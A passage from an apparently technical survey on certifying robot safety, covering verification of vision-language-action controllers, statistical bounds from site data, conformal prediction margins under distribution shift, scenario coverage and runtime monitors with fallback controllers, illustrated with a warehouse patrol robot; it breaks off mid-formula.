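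More realistic pictures don't remove this objection. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats reconstruct a place from photographs and show it from new angles. Peper and colleagues call them promising for simulation but regard their soundness as an open question. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly note that an earlier method, which verifies a camera-guided vehicle in a given 3D scene, captures only one set of conditions and one model of the camera. Someone therefore has to scan the hall again whenever staff move a rack.

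Developers already use generated video to evaluate robots without claiming a proof. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a robot's control software acts inside a video generator and people judge whether it succeeded. The paper warns that the generator may show a success where the real robot would have failed. A failure in a generated video is more informative, because engineers can try to reproduce it on the real robot.

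### Robots run by large models

Some newer robots get their plans from a language model, or their movements from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. No formal proof about a complete VLA appears to have been published by early October 2026, and Corsi and colleagues consider such models far beyond the reach of existing verification tools. Researchers have instead verified the plans that a large model produces, or a small component placed after the model.

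Plans are the easier case because they are short and explicit. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a language model proposes subgoals, a timetable and a trajectory, and a program tests them against a temporal-logic formula about places and times and returns a margin. If the hall robot must stay 0.5 metres from every rack and the planned path comes within 0.4 metres of one, the margin is −0.1 and the language model has to try again. Each check covers only one plan, so the program checks every new one. The check relies on the map, so if staff have moved a rack since the last update, a path through the rack's new position can pass.

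The formula can be wrong as well. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a planner for farm robots in which language models write both the mission plan and the formulas, and the model checker SPIN compares the two. The farmer doesn't need to learn temporal logic, but if the plan and the formulas contain the same misreading of the farmer's request, the plan passes. Wan and colleagues find a similar gap in two systems where a model writes its own constraints for a robot. Neither system compares those constraints with what the task requires.

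Much of the research on VLA safety reports measured improvements rather than proofs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate, from images, the value that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would compute exactly, and uses that estimate to steer the VLA's training away from unsafe states. This reduced a measure of accumulated safety violations by an average of 57% across five benchmarks. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that such a network carries no guarantee by itself, because its approximation may be wrong, so it has to be verified separately.

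Corsi and colleagues come closest to a proof. Their system, FEARL, divides the robot's software into a large controller, which can be a VLA, and a small safety module with two layers of 32 units. The controller condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module uses this list and simple measurements, such as 11 lidar distances, to choose the action. The engineers verify only the safety module, for rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close, and they allow the controller's numbers to take any value in their range. The VLA is therefore part of an unrestricted environment, and the proof holds even if the VLA completely misreads the scene, whatever the lighting.

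The proof covers part of the possible inputs. In a simulated indoor task with a small vision-language-action model (VLA) called SmolVLA, the tool certified 91.2% of them. The certification is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is wrong. For the remaining inputs, a separate program called a shield checks each action during operation and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield, the violation rate fell from 2.7% to zero. The success rate also fell, from 80.1% to 68.2%, although the shield replaced only about 1% of the actions.

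The team also tried a version of the system on a real wheeled robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a collision risk as high as 15% per run with the shield.

FEARL's rules apply to one action at a time and refer to what the safety sensors measure. As Corsi and colleagues point out, the rules cannot express that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table, because a lidar doesn't recognise glasses. They also depend on the lidar correctly measuring what is in front of the robot. If a pallet wrapped in shiny film deflects the rays, the safety module receives the same distances as it would in an empty aisle, and its certificate permits the robot to drive forward.

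## Can site data show that the environment model is complete enough?

Engineers can easily leave things out of an environment model, such as pallets wrapped in shiny film. After some months of patrols, they can compare the model with a record of what the robot met. If the record contains even one sequence of events that the model excludes, the model is incomplete. But a record cannot show that the model is complete, because it contains only what has happened, and a certificate requires the model to contain everything that can happen at the site. The record can still put an upper bound on how often the site departs from the model, provided that the site does not change.

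The record of what happens at the site has to come from outside the model. A log of the hall robot's percepts will never show that someone shoved it, because none of its percepts corresponds to a shove. Somebody has to find out about shoves by watching video or asking the people who work there.

### No departures in 3,000 encounters

Suppose a reviewer watches 3,000 encounters between the robot and people and finds none that the model excludes. If each encounter independently has probability *p* of being outside the model, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% for any *p* above about 0.001, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. For *n* encounters, the limit is

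$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any event that a reviewer can recognise, including failures to stop.

At 20 encounters a night, 3,000 encounters take five months, and a rate of 0.001 still allows about seven departures a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million encounters without a departure, or about 411 years.

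The encounters may also be less independent than they look. If the same fifteen people walk the same routes every night, the reviewer has seen a few situations many times. A more cautious reviewer would count nights instead of encounters, and 150 nights without a departure only limit the chance of a departure on a given night to 0.02.

Drift is a bigger problem. Suppose new lamps raise the rate of departures to 0.01. There is still an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the next night's 20 encounters will contain no departure. If so, a reviewer who adds that night to the total will report a slightly lower limit on the rate, 3/3,020, although the true rate is now about ten times that.

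### Kinds of event seen only once

The rule of three needs a reviewer who can tell what the model excludes. Another calculation uses only the variety in the record. The reviewer sorts 2,000 encounters into kinds, such as "person walks past" or "person backs out of an aisle with a trolley", and finds 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is

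$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{2000} = 0.6\%$$

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once. The problem goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

The method works because if one of the 2,000 encounters, picked at random, had come last, it would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 of the 2,000. This assumes that any encounter could equally well have come last. The assumption is false if forklifts start using the aisles tomorrow, because every encounter with a forklift then comes after the 2,000 already recorded.

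*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61/*n* for *n* encounters. With 2,000 encounters, the typical error could be 1.7 or 1.8 percentage points, three times the estimate. The hall is probably far from this worst case, which requires a large share of the encounters to be of kinds seen only once.

At 20 encounters a night, a 0.6% chance per encounter means that a new kind would appear about every eight nights. The estimate doesn't show what the new kind will be, whether the model already contains it, or whether it is dangerous. It also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the encounters. With only three kinds, "person", "vehicle" and "other", none would occur just once and the estimate would be zero. If the reviewer counted every combination of jacket, route and walking speed as a kind, nearly every encounter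 would be new.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing estimation to deployed machine learning systems and treats the choice of kinds as a key step. The kinds should capture the differences that affect reliability, but finer kinds have fewer examples each. The paper also extends the estimate to include kinds with too few examples to rely on, as well as kinds that never occurred. This is useful for the hall, because engineers who have recorded one encounter with a person on crutches still know very little about the next.

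### Margins from past errors

Engineers can also use site data to bound prediction error. Suppose the hall robot predicts where a person will be in one second, and its planner needs a margin for how far off the prediction may be. Conformal prediction derives this margin from past errors, without assuming anything about how people move or how the predictor works.

The engineers take *k* encounters that they did not use to train the predictor, known as the calibration set. For each one they measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position, and they sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability δ, the margin *C* is the *p*-th smallest error, where

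$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The error *R* in the next encounter then satisfies

$$P(R \le C) \ge 1-\delta$$

With 99 past errors and δ = 0.05, *p* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the planner adds 0.6 metres to the robot's usual clearance around each predicted position. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability at least 95%. For δ = 0.005, *p* would be 100, so 99 errors would not give a finite margin, and the engineers would need at least 199.

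The reasoning about places in the ranking requires exchangeability, meaning that the encounters, including the next one, would be just as probable in any other order. Independent encounters are exchangeable if the site stays the same, but not if it changes partway through, because the encounters under the new conditions then all come last.

Even at an unchanging site, the 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the engineers have only one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) quotes a bound for independent encounters. It implies that the true probability differs from the target by at most 0.06 on average with 99 past errors, and by at most 0.012 with 2,000. The 95% is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If 8% of people run, a margin that contains the errors for 99% of walkers but only 49% of runners still meets the target.

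In return, the margins can be much smaller than worst-case bounds. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares them with the safety standard ISO 13855, whose region contains any body movement up to a fixed speed. On recorded human movements, the median volume of the conformal regions was 7.6 times smaller. But the conformal regions are valid only if people keep moving like those in the recordings.

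### A planner among recorded pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, build such margins into a planner. A neural network predicts the paths of pedestrians, and at each step the planner looks for a path that stays at least the margin away from every predicted position. To cover a trip of *T* steps, they divide the permitted failure probability, δ, by *T*, since the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing. They prove that the whole trip is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the planner finds a path at every step and the robot's movements do not affect the pedestrians.

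In one simulation with three pedestrians, the team used 2,000 trajectories to train the predictor, 2,000 to calibrate it and 500 to test it. With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.0025, so the margin at each step is the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 calibration errors. The errors of all predictions made at the start of the trip stayed within their margins in 498 of the 500 tests (99.6%), compared with a guarantee of 95%. Dividing δ equally among the steps is cautious because errors at successive steps tend to occur together.

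In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the safety condition in one of 100 runs. This is within the permitted 5%, but the theorem does not strictly apply to this planner. The trip lasted 60 steps, but the team had enough trajectories to calculate margins for only 30. The team also used the smallest of several margins for each prediction distance, and let the planner violate the safety condition when it could find no other solution.

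The tests used recorded pedestrian trajectories, so the pedestrians could not react to the robot. Once people in the hall come to rely on the robot to stop, the errors from the first month may no longer be exchangeable with those from the sixth. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this effect.

Engineers working on real robots have to expect the robot and its surroundings to change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to detect failures of a two-armed robot. It lists changing conditions, operators' behavior, worn hardware and sensor drift as reasons their guarantee does not strictly hold in use.

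How much of it remains depends on the size of the change. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a lower limit for a variant in which the predictor keeps learning:

$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1 - 2\delta - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(P_i, P_{n+1})$$

Here *d*_TV is the total variation distance between the conditions of each past encounter, *P*ᵢ, and those of the next one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With δ = 0.05 and no drift, the limit is 90%. If a new shift pattern puts every past encounter at a distance of 0.1 from the next, the limit falls to 70%. It rises to 80% once half of the encounters in the record come from the new shift pattern.

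### A wider margin for a stated shift

Engineers who expect some change can widen the margin in advance. In robust conformal prediction, they choose a largest shift *r*, and the guarantee then holds for every distribution within that distance of the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give a general formula. For total variation distance, it reduces to using a higher place in the ranking:

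$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta+r) \rceil$$

If the distance is at most *r*, no event can lose more than *r* of its probability. A margin that contains 98% of errors under the old conditions therefore still contains at least 95% after a shift of 0.03. With 999 past errors and δ = 0.05, the places are:

| Largest shift *r* | Error used as the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 950th smallest |
| 0.01 | 960th smallest |
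| 0.03 | 980th smallest |
| 0.05 | None is large enough |

The last row shows that this form of the method can cover only small changes. A shift as large as the permitted failure probability could consist entirely of new errors larger than any in the record. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also notes that the method works only for some combinations of data size, failure probability and shift.

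Many real shifts are less harmful than the worst one of the same size. For example, repainting the hall's walls might change every camera image without changing the errors in predicting people's movements. *Robust Validation* (2020), which introduced the method, used a different measure of distance and set the permitted shift to 0.01. On five data sets where the ordinary method fell short of its target, the robust one exceeded it on average. The measured shifts ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all larger than the permitted shift, so the theorem did not guarantee those results.

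The remaining difficulty is choosing *r*. Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know the shift without prior knowledge. Their method makes *r* smaller by using something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from several traffic conditions. In operation, the robot measures the current condition, the model generates prediction errors typical of that condition, and a robust margin allows for the difference between generated and real errors.

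The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles whose speeds and destinations changed across ten environments. A planner with a fixed calibration set, as in Lindemann and colleagues' method, had frequent safety violations when it planned the trip only once. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the predictions were poor. Using generated errors without the robust margin also led to violations, while both robust versions met the 90% target in all ten environments with almost no violations.

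However, the model had been trained on data from five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between two of the training environments. The researchers also needed data from the new conditions, or from similar ones, to estimate *r*. In the hall, the robot could count the people it meets each hour and adjust its margins for a busy shift, but it could not detect a wet floor from that count.

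### A margin that corrects itself

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every prediction. The method keeps a working failure probability δₜ, which starts at the target δ, and updates it by

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - \text{err}_t)$$

Here errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the method reacts. A lower δₜ gives a wider margin.

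With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès use, one miss lowers δₜ from 0.05 to 0.04525. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 successes to undo a miss. If the hall changes so much that every error is larger than any in the record, δₜ falls below zero after eleven misses in a row. The method then sets an infinite margin, which no error can exceed, and the robot cannot drive anywhere until δₜ recovers.

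Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the site does, the share of misses in *T* predictions satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \delta\right| \le \frac{\max\{\delta_1,\,1-\delta_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

In this example, the right side is 191/*T*, which is still 0.19 after 1,000 predictions, but most of that allows for too few misses. Because δₜ can never fall below −γ, the number of misses can exceed 5% of the predictions by at most (0.05 + 0.005)/0.005 = 11. After 1,000 predictions, there can be at most 61 misses.

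This guarantee covers the average over all encounters and does not limit the risk in any single one. If the robot met 20 people a night, missed 7 of them every Friday and nobody on other nights, its average miss rate would be exactly 5%, but its Friday rate would be 35%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one. A miss means only that somebody was further from the predicted position than the margin allowed, so it need not be a collision.

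Holding the total so close to its target also has a drawback when nothing changes. In 10,000 independent encounters, an ideal margin with exactly a 5% chance of a miss would produce 500 misses, give or take about 22. The adaptive method can never exceed 511, so it has to react to bad luck as if the site had changed. Gui and colleagues show that its coverage therefore keeps fluctuating even at an unchanging site. They prove that an algorithm can avoid any extra penalty, in terms of growth rates, if the permitted deviation of the average shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*. A tighter limit makes the penalty unavoidable. Engineers can reduce the fluctuations by making the steps smaller over time, but a robot in its fifth year would then react slowly to new lamps.

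Robots have begun to use the adaptive method in crowds. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the method's margins to a controller that learns by trial and error. The controller succeeded in 96.93% of runs under the conditions it was trained for. It did much better than earlier methods when people changed speed, followed different rules of movement or walked in groups, and the team ran it on a real robot among sparse and dense crowds. These results were measured, not proved, because the theorem only limits how often the predictions miss, and a learned controller may still steer badly when the prediction is right.

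Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, connect the predictions to the robot's movements. Their planner proposes a path, and a separate program checks that it keeps the required clearance from every predicted position plus the margin. If the check fails, the program tries slower or stopping manoeuvres. For the share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone, they prove

$$\text{violations} \le \delta + \text{start-up term} + \text{missed people} + \text{unchecked actions}$$

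where the last two terms are the shares of steps in which the robot failed to track a relevant person or found no action that passed the check. They tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot and report a good balance of safety, success and speed compared with other methods.

The start-up term shrinks roughly like 1/log *T*, so halving it can take a million steps instead of a thousand. The term for missed people matters more in the hall. If glare hides someone in a tenth of all steps, the bound rises by ten percentage points. The robot cannot calculate this increase because it does not know whom it failed to detect. For the same reason, the adaptive update never counts these people as misses, so the margin stays the same.

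### Lists of scenarios and combinations

Engineers can list the situations that matter and test each one, rather than wait for them to occur on site. Each scenario is a short story, such as "a person steps out from behind a rack while the robot is passing". If the robot has been through 38 of 40 scenarios, its coverage is 95%. Scenarios specify the order of events, which is useful because a certificate depends on sequences. But the percentage depends on how the list is written. It rises if someone splits a tested scenario into five similar ones and falls if they add five untested ones, even though the robot and the hall haven't changed.

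A list of combinations is more systematic. The engineers choose factors, perhaps with the help of a standard for describing operating conditions, and give each a few settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, wet |
| Light | Old lamps, new lamps, off |
| People | None, few, many |
| Racks | Old layout, new layout |
| Battery | Full, low |

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. If that is too many to test, the engineers can cover every pair of settings, such as "wet floor, new lamps" and "low battery, many people", in as few as nine tests. These nine tests will expose any fault that appears whenever two particular settings occur together, but they leave out at least 44 of the 134 combinations of three settings. For example, a robot might cope with new lamps over a wet floor and with new lamps over a crowded aisle, but hit someone when all three conditions occur together,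 because a puddle lengthens its braking distance and reflects the lamps into its camera.

Both kinds of list give every entry the same weight. Testing 70 of 72 combinations counts as 97% coverage, even if the two missing ones make up a fifth of winter nights. The Good-Turing estimate, by contrast, weights events by how often they occur, so a rare but deadly event hardly affects it. Engineers need both measures and a separate judgement of how dangerous each missing case is.

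Testing all 72 combinations can still miss a factor that nobody listed. Suppose the engineers run every test with pallets wrapped in dull paper. Adding shiny film as a sixth factor gives 144 combinations, and the tests cover only the 72 without film. Coverage of the original list is 100%, but the robot has never been tested with the pallets that deflect its lidar, and more tests from the same list would not fix that.

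Ordinary patrols have the advantage that they can expose the robot to factors nobody thought of. If film appears on one night in a hundred, independently of other nights, 300 nights of patrols have a 95% chance of including at least one such night. But somebody has to notice the film, and the patrols will also miss it if the supplier doesn't switch to film until next year.

The engineers can look for unlisted factors by repeating tests with all five listed factors at the same settings. If the robot stops in time on eight nights and too late on two, something else differed between those nights. The difference may be chance, such as where a person happened to step out, or it may be a factor that belongs on the list. The engineers can check the video from the two bad nights for such a factor.

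## Can a robot notice a broken assumption in time?

To protect people when an assumption fails, a runtime monitor has to detect the failure while the robot can still respond. Engineers may later identify the failed assumption from video, but by then the robot has already stopped too late. The cruise-control monitor checked whether events such as "driver accelerates" followed a permitted sequence. Assumptions about grip, speed or probabilities are harder to check because the robot has to estimate these quantities from measurements.

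### Monitors derived from a proof

A robot's monitor has to check a condition that is stricter than the safety requirement and fails earlier. A check of the requirement itself, such as "the robot never touches anyone", would fail only after a collision, which the robot can't undo. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that checking the requirement itself may be enough for ordinary software, which can suspend itself and report an error.

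Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive this condition from the verified model. Their monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have got from one to the other:

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

α is one cycle of the model, *x* stands for the changing values and *x*⁺ for the values in the new measurement. The angle brackets mean that at least one run of α, starting from the old measurement, ends with the stated condition true. The theorem prover KeYmaera X turns the formula into arithmetic and proves that the result is correct, so the robot only has to insert its measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* explains that if the proof covered the old state and the check succeeds, the proof also covers the new state.

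Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank whose controller adjusts the flow at least once every ε seconds. To prevent an overflow, the model permits an inflow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the maximum level and *x* the current one. If the maximum is 10 litres, the tank contains 9.5 and ε is one second, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor rejects the request before the valve opens. If the controller requests 0.4, the tank should contain 9.9 litres a second later. If the sensor measures 10.2 instead, the monitor reports a violation, but the water is already above the maximum.

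The 2018 paper proves that a fallback controller can replace a bad decision without any loss of safety, because the decision has not yet had a physical effect. If the world deviates from the model, the fallback keeps the system safe as long as it intervenes when the deviation starts, but the system can't detect the deviation until later. Engineers therefore need a safety margin, and they can calculate one only if they assume a limit on how far the real system deviates from the model. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only the "earliest possible best-effort mitigation".

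If the hall robot's proof assumes a braking deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared, a monitor can check this from the robot's speed. A robot braking from 1.5 metres per second must slow to 1.3 or less within a tenth of a second. On the wet floor it is still moving at 1.4, so the monitor reports a violation. In the earlier example, the robot relied on its dry-floor stopping distance and hit an approaching person. The monitor would have reported the wet floor more than half a second before that collision, but the robot would already have been braking as hard as the floor allowed.

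The monitor's measurements provide no evidence about the brakes until the robot brakes. Even if the robot drives over wet concrete at constant speed for an hour, every measurement will match the model.

Measurement errors lengthen the delay. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres per second, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.1, and a monitor that must never raise a false alarm has to allow for that. It is then guaranteed to detect the wet floor only after more than 0.2 seconds of braking. The 2018 paper extends the method to such errors and to cases where the motors' effect differs from the command, such as when wheels slip. The robot can't measure slip directly, so the monitor infers it from changes in other quantities.

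### Obstacles that break the speed limit

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, monitored a single assumption, that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 metres per second. They modeled a delivery robot and its obstacles as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and used the model checker UPPAAL to verify that the robot is never moving when it meets an obstacle. In operation, a monitor observes obstacles inside a "reaction area" in front of the robot, and the robot brakes if one exceeds the speed limit.

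The team tested this in a simulation with one lane and one obstacle coming towards the robot. The robot avoided collisions when the obstacle kept to the limit and the reaction area was large enough. It also avoided some faster obstacles, which the proof did not cover. Collisions still occurred when the obstacle was too fast, even with a large reaction area, and when the area was small, even if the obstacle stayed below the limit. The team translated the verified model into Python by hand, so the proof does not cover the program that ran in the simulation.

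The hall robot would have the same problem with a person running towards it at 3 metres per second. Even if it brakes at once on a dry floor, it can stop before they meet only if the person is at least 2.8 metres away. If its camera can measure a runner's speed only within 2.5 metres, the monitor will correctly report the runner, but the robot will still be moving when they collide.

### Predictions from the model

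Some monitors look ahead. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, use a model written in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange events. Their monitor works in two stages:

1. It rejects any event that the model does not permit at that point.
2. If the event is permitted, it considers every continuation that the model still allows. It reports that a requirement is certain to hold if all continuations satisfy it, and certain to fail if none do. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

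The team tested the monitor on a simulated rover that measures radiation at several points in a nuclear store. If the level is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission. In the model, every sequence of events after a red reading ends with an abort, so the monitor can report two events before the abort that the rover can't complete its mission. Eight events before the end of a normal mission, the monitor confirms that the rover will have visited every point by the end.

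Over 27 runs, the monitor took less than 2 milliseconds per event. On artificial models with 200 states, it took about 0.7 seconds per event after more than six minutes of preparation. The second stage took nearly all of this time.

These predictions cover only what the model already makes inevitable. When the rover did something that the model forbids, the monitor rejected the event only when it happened. A similar monitor could alert the hall's technicians early that the robot will not finish its patrol, but not that somebody is about to shove it.

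### Assumptions that no sensor reports

The hall robot can't directly check whether its camera detects everyone, but it can collect evidence, such as how often the camera and the lidar disagree. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use such evidence to estimate the probability that a proof applies.

One way to detect a broken assumption is to verify the system under explicit assumptions and build a monitor for each that estimates the probability that it holds. Engineers calibrate each monitor on recorded data so that the assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which the monitor gives 0.8, and likewise for every other value. They then combine the estimates. If the proof needs two assumptions and the monitors give 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.72. Averaging them would give 0.85, which is too high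 because both assumptions must hold. If one monitor gave 1 and the other 0, the average would be 0.5 even though the proof did not apply.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined estimate overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most some amount, it overstates the probability of safety by at most the same amount. This works because the assumptions imply safety, so safety is at least as probable as they are. For errors in both directions, they prove that the average error is at most

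$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3$$

Here *e*₃ is the average error in estimating the assumptions. *e*₁ bounds how often the system is safe in runs that its model doesn't include, and *e*₂ bounds how often it is safe in runs that the model includes but the assumptions exclude. These two terms are small only if a broken assumption usually leads to failure, so the bound is weak for a robot with generous safety margins.

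The error bounds for the product also require a form of independence between the assumptions. In the hall, one puddle can affect both the brakes and the camera. If each assumption holds with probability 0.9 and they always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, but the product gives 0.81. This underestimate errs toward safety but causes unnecessary alarms.

The team tested the method on two simulated systems, a weak car that has to gather speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and whose fin sometimes jams. They measured how well each monitor separated safe from unsafe cases, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

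| System | First monitor | Second monitor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the car study, the highest estimates were still overconfident after the team had tuned the monitors to give cautious estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such estimates as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. Drift can also make the estimates overconfident, since a monitor calibrated under the old lamps might still give 0.9 under the new ones when the true probability is 0.5.

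### Comparing predictions with events

A probabilistic model makes predictions that a monitor can score. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, have the model give a probability for each possible next state, wait for the actual state and calculate a score such as the Brier score:

$$\sum_{s} (\text{predicted probability of } s - \text{outcome of } s)^2$$

The Brier score measures how far a model's predictions are from what happened. It adds up the squared differences between each state's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others, so a lower score is better. Suppose the model of the hall gives the robot a 0.01 probability of getting stuck in a doorway. A successful crossing then scores 0.0002, and a failed one scores 1.96. The average over many crossings should be about 0.020 if the model is right, but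 about 0.059 if the true probability has risen to 0.03.

The monitor reports an interval for the true average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval is correct after every observation, so engineers can check it each night without raising the risk of a false alarm. This guarantee holds even if the site changes, but it requires the robot to fully observe the states, so it doesn't help with people the camera fails to detect.

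Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight standard Markov chains by comparing deliberately corrupted models with the correct ones. When they replaced each probability with its inverse, rescaled to add up to 1, the monitor identified the worse model after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they only added random noise, it needed 71 to 105 observations for five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 for the other three. Each update took about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible next states.

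At a real site, nobody has the correct model for comparison, but engineers can calculate the average score their model would get if it were right. With the published formula and δ = 0.05, a monitor started on the day the doorways get worse would need roughly 2,200 crossings to exclude that value, or more than seven months at ten crossings a night. Because the score averages the whole history, a monitor that had already run for five years with a correct model would need about 4,200 crossings after the change.

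Engineers can design a monitor to give more weight to errors that matter for the requirement. For example, if a model implies that the robot can never leave a safe region once inside, a single departure matters more than many small errors within the region. In a small example of this kind, the weighted monitor detected the wrong model sooner than the unweighted one.

### Sixteen failures before the alarm

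A test designed for one particular change can react faster. To detect a rise in the doorway failure rate from 0.01 to 0.03, the robot keeps a running sum *S*, which starts at zero. After each crossing, it updates the sum by

$$S \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; S + \ln\frac{\text{probability of the outcome at rate } 0.03}{\text{probability of the outcome at rate } 0.01}\Big)$$

A failure adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.099. A success adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.0204. At the old rate, the sum falls on average and stays close to zero. At the new rate, it rises on average by

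$$0.03 \times 1.099 - 0.97 \times 0.0204 \approx 0.0132$$

per crossing. With an alarm threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, the robot needs roughly 6.9/0.0132 ≈ 525 crossings. The table shows the effect of other thresholds, assuming ten crossings a night:

| Threshold | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 350 crossings, 5 weeks | Over 10,000 crossings, almost 3 years |
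| ln 1000 | 525 crossings, 7.5 weeks | Over 100,000 crossings, 27 years |
| ln 10,000 | 700 crossings, 10 weeks | Over 1,000,000 crossings, 270 years |

Each step down the table raises the threshold, which makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds only 175 crossings to the delay. But a robot needs many such tests, and with a hundred of them at the middle threshold, it might have a false alarm every few months.

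During the 7.5 weeks, about 14 patrols fail instead of the usual five. The site can probably tolerate that, but not a similar number of collisions. Suppose the chance of hitting someone at a crossing rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. With a threshold of ln 1000, the test then needs about 530,000 crossings, or 146 years, and about 16 collisions occur before the alarm. Engineers who want to detect a dangerous change should therefore monitor something that happens much more often than accidents, such as wheel slip or late braking.

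The test also depends on the rate that the engineers expect after the change. If the true rate rises only to 0.017, the certificate no longer applies, because the proof about the doorways used an interval that ended at 0.015. Yet the sum would still fall on average, so the test would probably not detect the rise, and an alarm may take years. To catch smaller changes, engineers can run a second, slower test for a rise to 0.02.

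An alarm can also repair the model. Zhao and colleagues proposed interval change-point detection in 2020 for the interval Markov models that the hall robot's engineers might use. The idea is to find the moment of the change and stop counting older data, which would otherwise hold the estimate back. In the doorway example, the engineers can take the moment when the sum last left zero. If the alarm comes after 525 crossings with 16 failures, the new 95% interval is about 0.015 to 0.045. The model checker can then replace the guarantee of 0.86 for a complete patrol with one of about 0.63. (The interval is probably a little too high, since a run of bad luck makes an alarm more likely.)

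Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, detect drift without using probabilities. They record each run as a sequence of states and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into an earlier run. A patrol "dock, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, dock" differs from "dock, 1, 2, 3, dock" by two insertions. They report that these counts can distinguish runs with drift from runs without it in benchmark environments, even with random noise. The method needs no model of the environment, so an alarm does not identify which assumption has failed. It would also miss the wet floor if the robot still visited the same places in the same order.

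### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, gives a robot two controllers. A complex one drives the robot and may contain a neural network that nobody can verify. A simpler fallback controller takes over when a monitor detects a problem.

The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Let *F* be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the robot safe. At each check, the monitor lets the complex controller continue only if

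$$\text{Reach}_\varepsilon(x) \subseteq F$$

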